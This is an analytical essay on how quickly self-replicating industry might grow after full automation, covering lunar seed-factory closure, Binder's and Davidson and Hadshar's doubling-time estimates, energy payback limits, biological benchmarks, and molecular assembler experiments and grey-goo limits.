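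If a space industry makes 99.95% of its own equipment by mass, 10,000 tonnes of imports a year support 20 million tonnes of new equipment. A 100-tonne seed that doubles every year could then grow exponentially for about 18 years, to 29 million tonnes. At NASA's figure of 1.7 megawatts per 100 tonnes, this industry would use about 490 gigawatts, or 2.5% of humanity's present energy use. Imports would then limit growth to 20 million tonnes a year, so matching humanity's energy use would take nearly 60 more years unless landings increased or the industry made a larger share of its own equipment.

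Imported chips could therefore be enough for an early milestone, such as a space economy 1% the size of Earth's, but not for a Dyson swarm. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) describes a Dyson-sphere civilisation with 10¹⁹ tonnes of structures and machinery. If Earth sent 10,000 tonnes of chips a year for 50 years, that would provide about 50 billionths of a gram of chips for each tonne of structures and machinery.

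Metzger and colleagues similarly wrote that nearly full closure is "vastly easier to achieve than full closure", because chip-making equipment is heavy and would take up much of a young industry's capacity. In their model, without local chip-making, imports grow exponentially and even chips become too expensive to launch within a few decades.

The case against relying on imports is that the factory would need more than chips from Earth. It would also need bearings, seals, catalysts and reagents until it could make them, and each of these depends on other industries. Detailed American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, distinguish 402 industries. A robot factory wouldn't need many of them, such as restaurants, but making everything it needs could still mean moving hundreds of industries off Earth. Adding these industries would also slow the factory's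 growth, because it would have to copy their equipment too.

A large industry can share equipment that would be too heavy for a single small factory. Metzger and colleagues do not require each factory to contain a complete set of equipment, so one laboratory could make chips for the whole Moon. A 100-tonne seed could not support a 100,000-tonne chip plant, but the plant would be only 0.3% of the mass of a 29-million-tonne industry. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which an AGI operating away from Earth would import high-value components and use local materials for bulk mass, then gradually make more of the components itself. The AGI would probably depend on cooperation with Earth's economy for most of that period.

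With 99.95% closure and one-year doublings, builders have about 18 years to develop local chip-making before imports limit growth, and they can develop other industries at the same time. With two-week doublings, they have about six months. Incomplete closure is therefore a much bigger problem for the fastest estimates than for a ten- or twenty-year lunar programme.

### Fast estimates that assume closure

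Several of the fastest growth estimates depend on full or nearly full closure without explaining how a space industry would achieve it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that if useful robots could copy themselves as fast as fruit flies, industry as a whole might double about as quickly. That condition includes closure, because robots that need imported chips can't fully copy themselves.

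Davidson considers supply chains more carefully for Earth than for space. In his essay for Forethought, he notes that no country could make semiconductors alone without a large short-term loss of productivity, and he imagines output falling to a third if trade suddenly stopped. He thinks a country might accept this because rapid growth would soon make up the loss. He also says that capturing all the Sun's energy could raise output a billionfold if raw materials are not a bottleneck, but he does not discuss how an industry in space would make its chips.

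Shubov estimates that a factory using local materials would need about 50 doublings to become a Dyson-sphere civilisation. His outline of the factory covers electricity, metals, plastic, propellant, assembly and transport, but does not mention chips. The number of doublings can be used to estimate how long the growth would take only if the factory makes almost all of its own equipment, or if imports also double about 50 times.

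Metzger and colleagues also assume full closure in their spreadsheet rather than deriving it. They set targets of 90%, 95%, 99% and 100% for the share of electronics made locally in the last four generations of equipment, and say growth can slow down if the industry misses them. They assume the industry has met the 100% target by the time it is tripling every year in the asteroid belt.

### What advanced AI could change

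AI could do much of the design work that the NASA team had to skip. Closure is a repetitive engineering problem, because each missing part requires a new machine, which may contain other parts the factory can't make. Many AI engineers could compile the full parts list, look for gaps and redesign machines to use fewer elements and fewer kinds of parts. The drop from 2,984 to 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory shows how much a simpler list of materials could help, though nobody has demonstrated that a complete factory can work with only 18 elements.

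Smaller chip plants might also be possible. Manufacturers on Earth build huge plants partly to make enormous numbers of chips cheaply. An early lunar industry would need far fewer, and Metzger and colleagues expect its first chips to have less densely packed circuits than those from Earth. AI could help design slow, compact equipment, such as machines that draw circuits directly with electron beams. Molecular nanotechnology, if it works, would remove much of the mass penalty, because the same small machines could make both simple and complex parts.

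Ellery's vacuum tubes are poorly suited to running advanced AI. An AI chip contains around 100 billion transistors, so replacing each with a one-gram tube would take 100,000 tonnes of tubes. His factory could use simpler control circuits, but an industry run by advanced AI would need imported chips, local chip-making or a link to computers on Earth. Such a link would work reasonably well from the Moon, but the signal delay would be a serious problem in the asteroid belt. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, says that a self-replicating probe needs sufficiently capable AI to function at all.

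Lunar soil contains limited copper, however good the designs are. Even with complete plans, robots would still have to build the refineries, chemical plants and tool shops, then test whether the parts they make last. Turyshev, whose estimate does not assume AGI, thinks pilot plants for local resources are a credible goal within 10 to 20 years, while broad replacement of industrial equipment would take further decades.

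## Growth models of a fully automated economy on Earth

Full closure is hard to achieve in designs for lunar factories, but a large industrial economy already makes almost everything it needs, including its own factories. If robots did all the work, the economy as a whole could copy itself, and its doubling time could be calculated from statistics that governments already collect. Damon Binder (2026) and Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025) estimated that the physical output of such an economy on Earth could double about once a year.

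### Binder's calculation

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from American input-output tables for 2017 and uses 398 of their 402 industries. Binder adds official figures for the buildings and equipment that each industry holds and how fast they wear out. This capital, including public roads, water systems and power utilities, is worth about $34 trillion. He then replaces every worker with robots and computer chips, ignores foreign trade, and uses a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

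A toy economy with two industries shows the method. It has 150 identical machines, some making steel and the rest building more machines. Each steelmaking machine produces 20 tonnes a year, and each of the others builds one machine a year, using 10 tonnes of steel. One machine in 15 wears out each year.

The economy grows fastest with 50 machines making steel and 100 building machines. The 50 produce 1,000 tonnes of steel, exactly enough for the 100 new machines that the others can build. Ten old machines wear out, so the stock grows by 90, or 60% a year. With 75 machines on each job, the economy builds only 75 new ones and half the steel is wasted. With 30 making steel, there is only enough steel for 60 new machines, and half the machines meant to build others are idle. If new machines start work immediately and a third of all machines always make steel, the stock doubles every 14 months.

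For many industries, the same reasoning gives the equation

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of each industry's output. A is what the industries use up per unit of output, D is what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and B is how much equipment they hold. The growth rate is g, and von Neumann's maximum is the highest g at which all industries can grow together. In the toy economy, g is 2/3 − 1/15, or 0.6 a year. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by g.

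Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and, working around the clock, replaces about four full-time workers. At a human wage of $30 an hour, it pays for itself in six weeks. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers. The worker estimate for the server relies on Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ calculations a second would match a human brain, and the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. In a discussion below *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot, though he expects them to fall quickly.

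### How fast the economy doubles

The table gives Binder's results as doubling times in months, with each row adding to the one above.

| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night, with realistic stoppages | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and chips | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
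| Construction and delivery delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

He expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, so with delays included it would double every 9 to 14 months if it reinvested everything. The delays average one month for equipment and six for buildings, which is short by present standards. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Data from other rich countries give similar growth rates.

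In Binder's series, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18 if plants run day and night. Growth would still be extremely fast by historical standards, but the 44 doublings between humanity's present energy use and the Sun's output would take about 25 years longer. This suggests that the rise would slow growth significantly, contrary to what Binder writes in his August article.

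Scarce metals make little difference, partly because mining is only about 1% of output. Oil is a bigger problem because building four times today's stock of capital would use up most of the remaining reserves, and burning coal instead would be catastrophic for the climate. Not counting construction delays, an economy that ran entirely on electricity from solar panels and batteries would double every 18 months, and one that ran on nuclear power would double every 17 months. Binder says giving up fossil fuels at today's production costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one. His headline figure of "about a year" includes only part of this slowdown.

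### Getting there from today's economy

An economy can grow at the maximum rate only with the right mix of industries, and no country has that mix. Suppose the toy economy starts with 140 machines that can only make steel and 10 that can only build machines. At first it builds 10 machines a year and loses 10 to wear, so it doesn't grow. If every new machine is used to build more machines until the mix is right, the number of machines takes about three years to double, and then 14 months to double again.

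The United States has a similar problem, because it makes a lot of consumer goods and services and relatively few machine tools. Binder modelled the transition with 71 industry groups, holding household consumption at its present level. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months because they start so small. Electricity output takes about four years to double and another two to double again, because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. The economy has tens of millions of robots by then.

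Demolishing buildings that the new economy doesn't need would save a few months at most, because people still use most of them and houses can't be turned into machine tools. If the economy invested only 30% of its output and every project took a year, the first doubling of electricity would take nearly seven years.

These estimates count years from when AI and robots can do every job, so they exclude any delay between AGI and capable robots. Binder expects that delay to be short, because a system that can do all remote work should also be able to control a robot arm.

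### Older and cheaper ways of making things

Both calculations assume that robots use the production methods of 2017, which companies chose when workers were expensive and loans were cheap. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets the methods change but assumes no new technology. His central estimate of the doubling time then becomes four to eight months.

Part of the gain comes from dropping offices, payroll departments and other things that factories need only because people work there. This change alone gives a doubling time of about nine and a half months. Using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner also helps. An economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine is a negligible part of the economy for almost all of its working life. Binder is less sure of the gain from cheaper equipment, because it depends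 on how flimsy each kind of equipment can be.

Binder also found that the American economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as that of 2017 if labour had been free. Since then, manufacturers have replaced workers with expensive machines, which raises output per worker but ties up more capital. With cheap robot workers, some of the old methods would become attractive again. Binder could compare only 97 of the 398 products across the decades, so this part of the estimate is rather speculative.

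### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate

Davidson and Hadshar use much simpler arithmetic in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), labelled a "rough research note". In their first stage, people still do the physical work but AI directs them, perhaps through phones that watch workers and give them advice. They estimate that workers could become about twice as productive and firms about three times, and that the number of manual workers could double as office workers lose their jobs. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to a tenfold rise in physical output.

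This estimate looks too high. Good firms are productive partly because they have good workers, so multiplying the two gains probably counts some of the same improvement twice. Binder cites official data in which a factory at the 90th percentile produces only about 50% more than the average from the same inputs, and he thinks AI could close about a third of the gap between good and bad plants. Ten times the output would also need far more materials and energy, and in his transition model electricity takes about six years to quadruple.

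The second stage begins when robots replace the human workers and can build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. The first compares the value that factories add in a year with the value of their capital. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital (the note prints billions by mistake), so capital would take about two years to reproduce its own value. They think running factories at night would shorten this time by more than paying for labour would lengthen it. Better management by AI could make production two to four times faster, which would bring the doubling time to a year or less.

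Their other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive does $240,000 of work a year and would earn back its $100,000 price in five months. But that price covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that makes the robot. Rapid growth requires new factories, and the robots have to pay for them within a year or two instead of ten, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human office work and engineering lowers it to about one year. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight.

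The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it seems. Davidson and Hadshar thank him and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting the comparison between factory output and capital, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments. Both estimates use data from the same American statistics agency. Binder's version is more reliable because it includes the mines and power stations that supply the factories. Davidson and Hadshar are less definite than their headline suggests. At one point they conclude only that early doublings would take "a few years, rather than months or decades".

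For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. The numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years while demand was strong, although their makers could get parts and workers from the rest of the economy.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they think the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. For the economy as a whole, their figure is three doublings. If doublings took one year at first, sped up at that pace and never took less than two weeks, 44 of them would take about seven years. This derived figure requires the same learning to continue for about 15 doublings, a roughly 30,000-fold expansion, with the other 29 taking place off Earth at two weeks each.

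### Possible and likely are different questions

Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), and commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but shows "very little about its likelihood". This seems right about the calculation itself, because von Neumann's method gives the fastest growth that the machinery allows in an economy that puts growth above everything else. By contrast, the United States currently consumes about four-fifths of what it produces.

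Binder argues separately that competition would make this growth happen. If two countries start at the same size, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first is about twice as large after two years. He thinks few governments would accept falling behind this way, and that a ban in one place would move the factories to another. He also argues that slow adoption, or a few tasks that still need people, would delay the growth but not prevent it.

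A reader of the series asked who would buy all the output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Others replied that an arms race or an ideological project could absorb any amount of production. Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That increase amounts to fewer than four doublings, while a space industry that captured much of the Sun's light would need dozens. Ordinary consumer demand therefore explains very little of the growth in the largest space estimates.

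### What changes off Earth

Binder, Davidson and Hadshar did not model industry in space. Their doubling times could apply there only if a space industry had the same full range of suppliers, and several inputs would differ.

| Input | How space differs from Earth | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Existing industry | There is none | Adds a start-up delay and extra doublings |
| Sunlight | Nearly constant in some orbits, but most of the Moon has two-week nights and the asteroid belt gets weak light | Faster in good locations, slower elsewhere |
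| Fossil fuels | None | Slower |
| Air and water | No free air for cooling or burning fuel, and little accessible water | Slower |
| Metal ores | Fewer rich deposits of some metals, such as copper | Slower |
| Shipping | Imports take days to reach the Moon and over a year to reach the asteroid belt | Slower |
| Permits and neighbours | Fewer local objections | Probably faster |

One advantage of starting a space industry from nothing is that engineers can send a seed factory with the best mix of machines for growth, rather than spend years converting an economy of shops and houses.

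Sunlight could make growth in space considerably faster. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) notes that solar panels in the right orbits get stronger and steadier light than panels on Earth. In Binder's model, a solar-powered economy doubles every 18 months with only four hours of battery storage, which he agrees is not enough. If steady sunlight made energy as cheap to expand in space as fossil fuel is on Earth, the doubling time would fall to about 11 months, other things being equal. Energy payback time also limits how fast the economy can grow.

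Poor ores slow growth surprisingly little in Binder's model, where the economy still doubles every 13 months even if iron and precious-metal mines need 20 times as much equipment. But mines on Earth concentrate ore before smelting it, which may not work for lunar soil. In rock with less than about 0.1% copper, the metal sits inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. The copper concentration in lunar soil is about a seventieth of that threshold, so a lunar industry would presumably use aluminium wiring instead.

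Several modest handicaps could together slow growth a lot. Suppose each steel-making machine in the toy economy produces 5 tonnes a year off Earth instead of 20, because it also has to supply its own oxygen and get rid of its own heat. The doubling time then rises from 14 months to 31. If dust and radiation also make machines wear out twice as fast, it rises to three and a half years. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has published input-output tables for the Moon that could replace them.

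Shipping delays hurt fast-growing industries most. If machines could grow at rate a without delays, and each new machine spends time τ in transit before it starts work, the actual growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

An industry that would otherwise double every eight months would double every 16 months if it sent all its new machines on the 15-month trip to Ceres. If its machines were ten times as productive, it would double every 25 days without the delay but every five and a half months with it, so the tenfold improvement would make growth only about three times faster. Industry that builds and uses its machines in the same place avoids most of this delay.

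Binder's 1947 methods might also suit a lunar factory because older equipment contains fewer electronics, which would make closure easier. But the old factories in his calculation still get their robots and chips from the 2017 economy, much as a lunar factory would get them from Earth.

### Would industry stay on Earth first?

In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an 80,000 Hours interview, the researcher estimates that industry could use 5% to 10% of the sunlight reaching Earth before approaching the limit of what the planet can sustain. The main obstacle beyond that is waste heat. The limit is at least 500 times humanity's present energy use, or about nine doublings. If total energy use followed Binder's path for electricity, with later doublings taking one to two years each, it would reach this limit about 13 to 20 years after full automation. None of these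 writers gives that range. Heat alone would therefore take more than a decade to push industry off the planet, unless doublings became much faster.

A comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, apparently by Davidson, suggests that Earth has room for so many orders of magnitude of growth that one country could gain decisive power without going to space. He presents this as a guess and does not predict when industry would leave Earth, but if the guess is right, countries have one less reason to expand into space quickly.

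Faster doubling on Earth is another reason to wait before sending machines to space. Suppose that machines double every year on Earth and every two years in space. If a country sends 100 tonnes of machinery now, it has 141 tonnes in space after a year. If it waits a year, it has 200 tonnes to send. Ignoring launch costs, a planner who wants the largest possible space industry in the distant future should keep most machines on Earth as long as growth is faster there. That changes when Earth starts to fill up, or when a rival might claim the best sites first.

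One commenter on the post argued that anyone able to build self-copying factories in space could also build them on Earth and would be racing to do so, which would keep any country from getting a long head start. The post's author replied that a weaker country could still overtake the leader by turning to space if it invested heavily or started early enough. Another commenter doubted that a country could do this secretly, arguing that current work on space manufacturing is as far from a self-copying factory as a medieval blacksmith is from a modern gigafactory. That commenter thought closing the gap quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo.

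Cheap energy in space could draw some industry off Earth sooner. Several technology companies plan data centres in orbit, and Forethought's podcast *Will we put data centers in space* explains that the case for them depends on SpaceX's Starship rocket cutting launch costs to about $100 a kilogram. A listener put the chance of that happening by 2032 at under 5%. Factories on Earth would build these data centres, so they could create a large space business without any self-sustaining growth in space.

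A robot economy could grow mostly on Earth at first and still start early in space. A 100-tonne seed is a tiny fraction of its output, so sending one would barely slow growth on Earth. Engineers could then begin the slow process of learning which machines last in dust and vacuum, and a larger economy on Earth could later send much larger shipments of the designs that survive.

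## Physical limits on self-copying machines, including molecular nanotechnology

Binder's estimate that a robot economy would double about once a year assumes 2017 production methods. Better technology could shorten the doubling time, but a machine that copies itself must first collect the energy needed to build the copy.

### Energy payback time

Energy payback time is how long an energy system must run to produce the energy that went into building it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day pays back in ten days. If all its output goes into making more panels, which start work at once, the stock grows at the rate

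g = 1 / payback time

and doubles in 0.69 times the payback time, or about a week. An economy that runs on these panels can't keep growing faster than that, even if everything else in it is free.

In the fourth part of his series, published in June 2026, Binder calculates a similar figure for each American industry, the time its equipment must run to make everything needed to replace itself. If the economy ran on electricity from today's solar panels, this would take 1.6 years for power generation, about a month for machine tools and 19 days for steel. Energy is by far the slowest part, but in Binder's model, free energy would shorten the fastest possible doubling time of today's economy only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then hold growth back.

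Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, mostly because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. Binder designs a system that lasts one year. His panel is a plastic film that weighs 100 grams per square metre, which robots unroll on the ground and pin down with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light strongly, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre takes about 4 megajoules to make and delivers 40 watts on average at a sunny site, so it generates the energy used to make the film alone in little more than a day.

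Building the equipment to deliver the power takes more energy than building the equipment to collect it. Binder assumes aluminium lines 1,000 kilometres long, and batteries that turn iron ore into iron and back to supply power at night. The whole system takes 10.4 days to generate as much energy as was used to build it, and cables, converters and transmission lines account for nearly two-thirds of that energy. If factories used the power on the spot, it would take 4.3 days. If each material in the 1,000-kilometre system were made with the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, it would take 3.4 days.

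The factories that make all this also take energy to build. In a fast-growing economy most factories are new and have made little so far, so each product has to carry a larger share of its factory's energy cost. Binder's equation for the growth rate becomes

g × (P + gK) = 1

Here P is the 10.4-day payback time without factories. K is the sum, over all production steps, of each step's share of P multiplied by the number of days its factory must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. Aluminium smelting accounts for three days of P and a smelter must run for 16 days, so smelting contributes nearly 50 of K's total of 154. Solving the equation gives a doubling time of 13 days. Processing materials and building the factories also take time, which raises the doubling time to 16 days.

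Binder compares four versions of the system, with and without storage and long-distance lines. The shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even if transport adds as much as 12 days at every link in the supply chain. With factories as heavy as today's, the 1,000-kilometre version with storage would double in about 32 days.

The design assumes decades of engineering advances, so it gives little indication of the start-up delay. Its battery catalyst, for example, has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests and would need to last a year. Binder used the AI model Claude to size the 36 kinds of factory. He counts the energy needed to build trucks and field robots, but does not work out how quickly an economy could produce robots, chips and vehicles, which have much longer supply chains. He thinks these could limit growth more than energy does. His result is therefore an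 upper limit on how fast a whole economy could double, and actual growth could be much slower.

The design is also meant for Earth. Its batteries take oxygen from the air, and about two-thirds of the film's mass is plastic, which requires carbon, an element scarce in lunar soil. But a collector in constant sunlight near Earth's orbit receives nearly seven times as much light as the average at Binder's site, and it needs no battery. If the same film worked equally well in space, it would recover the energy used to make it in about four hours. That derived figure excludes everything else a space industry would need and assumes that the film survives the radiation.

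### How fast living things copy themselves

The fastest microscopic algae double every couple of hours, using only sunlight, air, water and minerals. In a note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate the speed of the last stage of an industrial explosion, when very small machines can build almost anything. They expect machines to shrink because small objects are faster to build. A small object has more surface for its mass, so it can take in materials faster.

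Some bacteria double in well under an hour, but Davidson and Hadshar think bacteria may be too simple to rebuild a complex economy, so they look at animals with brains. At 29°C a fruit fly takes a week to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so two flies could become 202 in eight days, a doubling time of just over a day. Rats, their more cautious example, can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

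Flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, so their doubling times leave out most of the supply chain. Algae are a better comparison for a seed factory because they build themselves from raw materials. But as Binder points out, algae can't generate electricity, form large stable structures or send energy over long distances. One reader of the note proposed breeding small, fast-growing creatures and merging them into large biological robots through something like insect metamorphosis. These robots might help build factories on Earth, but off Earth they would need air, water and warmth.

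Davidson and Hadshar also check whether robots could become this fast before reaching the maximum number Earth can support. They start with 100,000 humanoid robots that double in a year. If 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth powered robots that each use 100 watts, as a human body does, the planet could support 100 trillion of them, a billion times the starting number. In their middle case, falling costs make the doubling time ten times shorter for every thousandfold increase in production, so it would fall from a year to about nine hours. Their cautious case gives a few days, and their most aggressive case gives less than a second, which shows that the method itself includes no physical limit.

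The result depends heavily on how few humanoid robots exist today. Power stations, mines and factories are already common, so they have far less room to multiply. Davidson and Hadshar warn that slower progress in some other kind of equipment could slow overall growth. Industry could grow only about 500-fold from today before its energy use reached 5% of Earth's sunlight. In their middle case, that much growth would shorten a one-year doubling time to about six and a half weeks. Faster doublings would need further growth off Earth or advances that don't depend on production experience. One reader expected a superintelligence to learn much more from each doubling than people do, which would also shorten the time.

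### Does biology set a ceiling or a floor?

Davidson and Hadshar treat biological doubling times as an upper bound on how fast robots could multiply. A reader argued that they are a lower bound on that speed, since there is no reason evolution would have produced the fastest possible design. The reader compared the claim to treating a cheetah's speed as the limit for a robot.

Freitas and Merkle also regard organisms as a benchmark for the minimum performance of future self-copying machines. They compared the copying times of 126 species and nine real or proposed machines, and fitted the formula

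t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

where t is the copying time in seconds and M is the mass in kilograms. It gives about 40 minutes for a bacterium, seven months for something that weighs a kilogram and ten years for 100 tonnes. NASA's proposed lunar factory, with its assumed replication time of one year, would be ten times faster than this trend.

Freitas and Merkle think nanotechnology could eventually be 10 to 100 times more efficient at copying than organisms of the same size, though it would use more power. But their early design for a molecular machine would need to copy itself at least a thousand times faster to match organisms.

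Biology shows that some complex systems can double in hours, but this is weak evidence about how fast a whole industry could double. The copying speeds that evolution has reached are clearly not an upper limit for engineering, but machines may not match them. A bacterium copies quickly partly because it makes only bacteria, whereas a machine population that has to produce chips, metals and spacecraft has far more to copy.

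### Drexler's assemblers

The fastest published copying times for machines come from molecular nanotechnology. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed an "assembler", a machine smaller than a cell with a robot arm that adds atoms or small groups of atoms to a growing structure. Freitas and Merkle reprint his calculation. An assembler arm would be about 50 million times shorter than a human arm, so it could move back and forth about 50 million times as often, but Drexler assumed only a million steps a second. He estimated that an assembler with several arms and a simple computer would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, and rounded this up to a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

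If each assembler took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one assembler would become 68 billion after 36 doublings, or ten hours. The copies would weigh a ton in less than a day.

Drexler imagines this copying happening in a bottle of chemicals that supply all the materials and energy, so his 1,000 seconds leave out mining, purifying and shipping. Freitas and Merkle also leave these out when they say that factories with the same copying time could expand a millionfold in about two and a half days. Their figure also looks like an arithmetic slip, since the 20 doublings required would take only about five and a half hours at 1,000 seconds each.

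### Smalley's objections

The best-known critic of assemblers was the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces an exchange of letters between him and Drexler. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need several tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space, and that atoms would stick to them and could not be released.

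Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers. An arm would hold a whole reactive molecule in the right position, and the molecule's atoms would stay in place because they are already bonded to each other. Enzymes also drive reactions in living cells without fingers.

Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. The ones he knew worked only in water, and biology can't make steel, copper or a silicon crystal. He also asked what chemistry the assembler would use if it worked without water. Drexler described small factories in which conveyors and mechanical arms bring molecules together. Holding the molecules in position would keep the wrong ones apart and so prevent most unwanted reactions. He claimed that well-chosen reactions could run about a million times a second with very few errors.

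In his last letter, Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He expected the reactions that work reliably this way to make up "a very, very short list". This was his strongest argument, because a machine that can perform only a few reactions can't make all of its own parts.

### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has since tested reactions of this kind. Freitas and Merkle helped develop the ideas and co-wrote the main papers.

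A scanning tunnelling microscope normally images a surface by moving a sharp metal tip across it, but researchers often don't know exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip. The company reversed this arrangement by moving a flat silicon chip above tall molecules that stand on another surface. Each molecule acts as both a microscope tip and a chemical tool. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, used these molecules to pull single hydrogen atoms off silicon. They succeeded in 27 of 28 trials, according to *Mechanosynthesis*, an article for people interested in cryonics.

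Adding atoms is harder. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) attach a pair of carbon atoms to silicon at four degrees above absolute zero. They first remove two hydrogen atoms from a chosen spot on the silicon, then remove a protective iodine atom from a tool molecule to expose the carbon pair. With the voltage at zero, they bring the two surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonds to the silicon. When they pull the surfaces apart, the carbon pair breaks off the tool and stays on the silicon.

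Cowie and colleagues attached the first carbon pair as intended in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They also attached a second pair to the first, making a chain of four carbon atoms, their longest. Building two such chains side by side took four steps, with success rates between 84% and 97%. Multiplying the four rates gives a 70% chance of completing the pattern without a mistake.

Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tested adding carbon and removing silicon atoms. *Mechanosynthesis* reports that a redesigned tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the less extreme temperature of 77 kelvin. In one case the researchers spotted an unwanted silicon atom and removed it, a simple form of error correction.

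*Mechanosynthesis* concludes that fat and sticky fingers have turned out to be "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions", at least in these systems. That seems right, because the experiments achieved precise chemistry in a vacuum without enzymes, which Smalley doubted anyone could do.

His point about the list of reactions holds for now. The team can remove hydrogen, add pairs of carbon atoms and remove silicon, and each reaction uses up the molecule that performs it. Accuracy would also have to improve enormously, because even one error per million steps would leave a thousand mistakes in a machine of a billion atoms. Drexler's arm would make a million moves a second, whereas the company's researchers stop to take an image after every small step towards the surface.

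AI may speed this work up. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that manipulates individual molecules. More capable AI could also design tool molecules and run many microscopes at once. But *Mechanosynthesis* lists reloading the tools, working in parallel and building useful three-dimensional products among the remaining problems, and nobody knows how many years of experiments those would take. Drexler reminded Smalley of Smalley's own remark, which so far fits both men fairly well, that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, and those who call it impossible are probably wrong.

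### Copying quickly is different from capturing resources

Even if assemblers work, their copying time is a poor predictor of how long they would take to use a planet's resources. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) calculates both times for "grey goo", a scenario in which runaway replicators turn all life on Earth into copies of themselves.

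The simplest replicator in Robert Freitas's "Some Limits to Global Ecophagy" has 70 million atoms and copies itself in 100 seconds. If nothing else slowed it down, one replicator could make enough copies in about two hours to convert all living matter. Spreading would take longer, because replicators travelling at wind speed need about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point, or six hours from 10,000 points.

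Waste heat is a much tighter limit. Freitas assumes that making a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 megajoules, roughly twice the figure that Freitas and Merkle give for growing bacteria. If the replicators warm the Earth by only about 4°C, they need around 20 months to convert all living matter. If they heat it to an average of 27°C, they reach the heat limit after converting 0.001% of living matter. Total power can't rise after that, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the last 17 doublings take about seven months.

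| What the replicators consume | Time for one copy | Total time if only copying mattered | Total time with other limits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living matter, with Earth about 4°C warmer | 100 seconds | 2 hours | 20 months | Waste heat |
| Living matter, with Earth at 27°C | 100 seconds | 2 hours | 7 months | Waste heat |
| Carbon in the air | 46 minutes | About 2 days | 74 days | Replicators block each other's sunlight |
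| Rock on all of Earth's land, until replicators weigh as much as all life | Not given | Not given | 2.6 years | Sunlight |

All the times come from Freitas except the two days for carbon in the air, which follows from his growth formula.

Peter McCluskey replied that replicators could move heat away from where they are working, and that they would not need to convert all living matter quickly. Moving heat around would prevent local overheating, but it would not change the limit for the whole planet, because the heat still has to escape into space. A large space industry likewise would not need to convert the whole solar system quickly, since it could use a tiny fraction of the available material.

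More efficient chemistry would make a bigger difference. Drexler thinks that nearly reversible reactions could cut the energy released to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. This would shorten the 20 months to about 14 hours, but in 2000 Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it. The first molecular assembler that Freitas and Merkle designed would use between 3,800 and 15,000 megajoules per kilogram. Because this range is so wide, any capture time based on nanotechnology depends mostly on the energy use it assumes.

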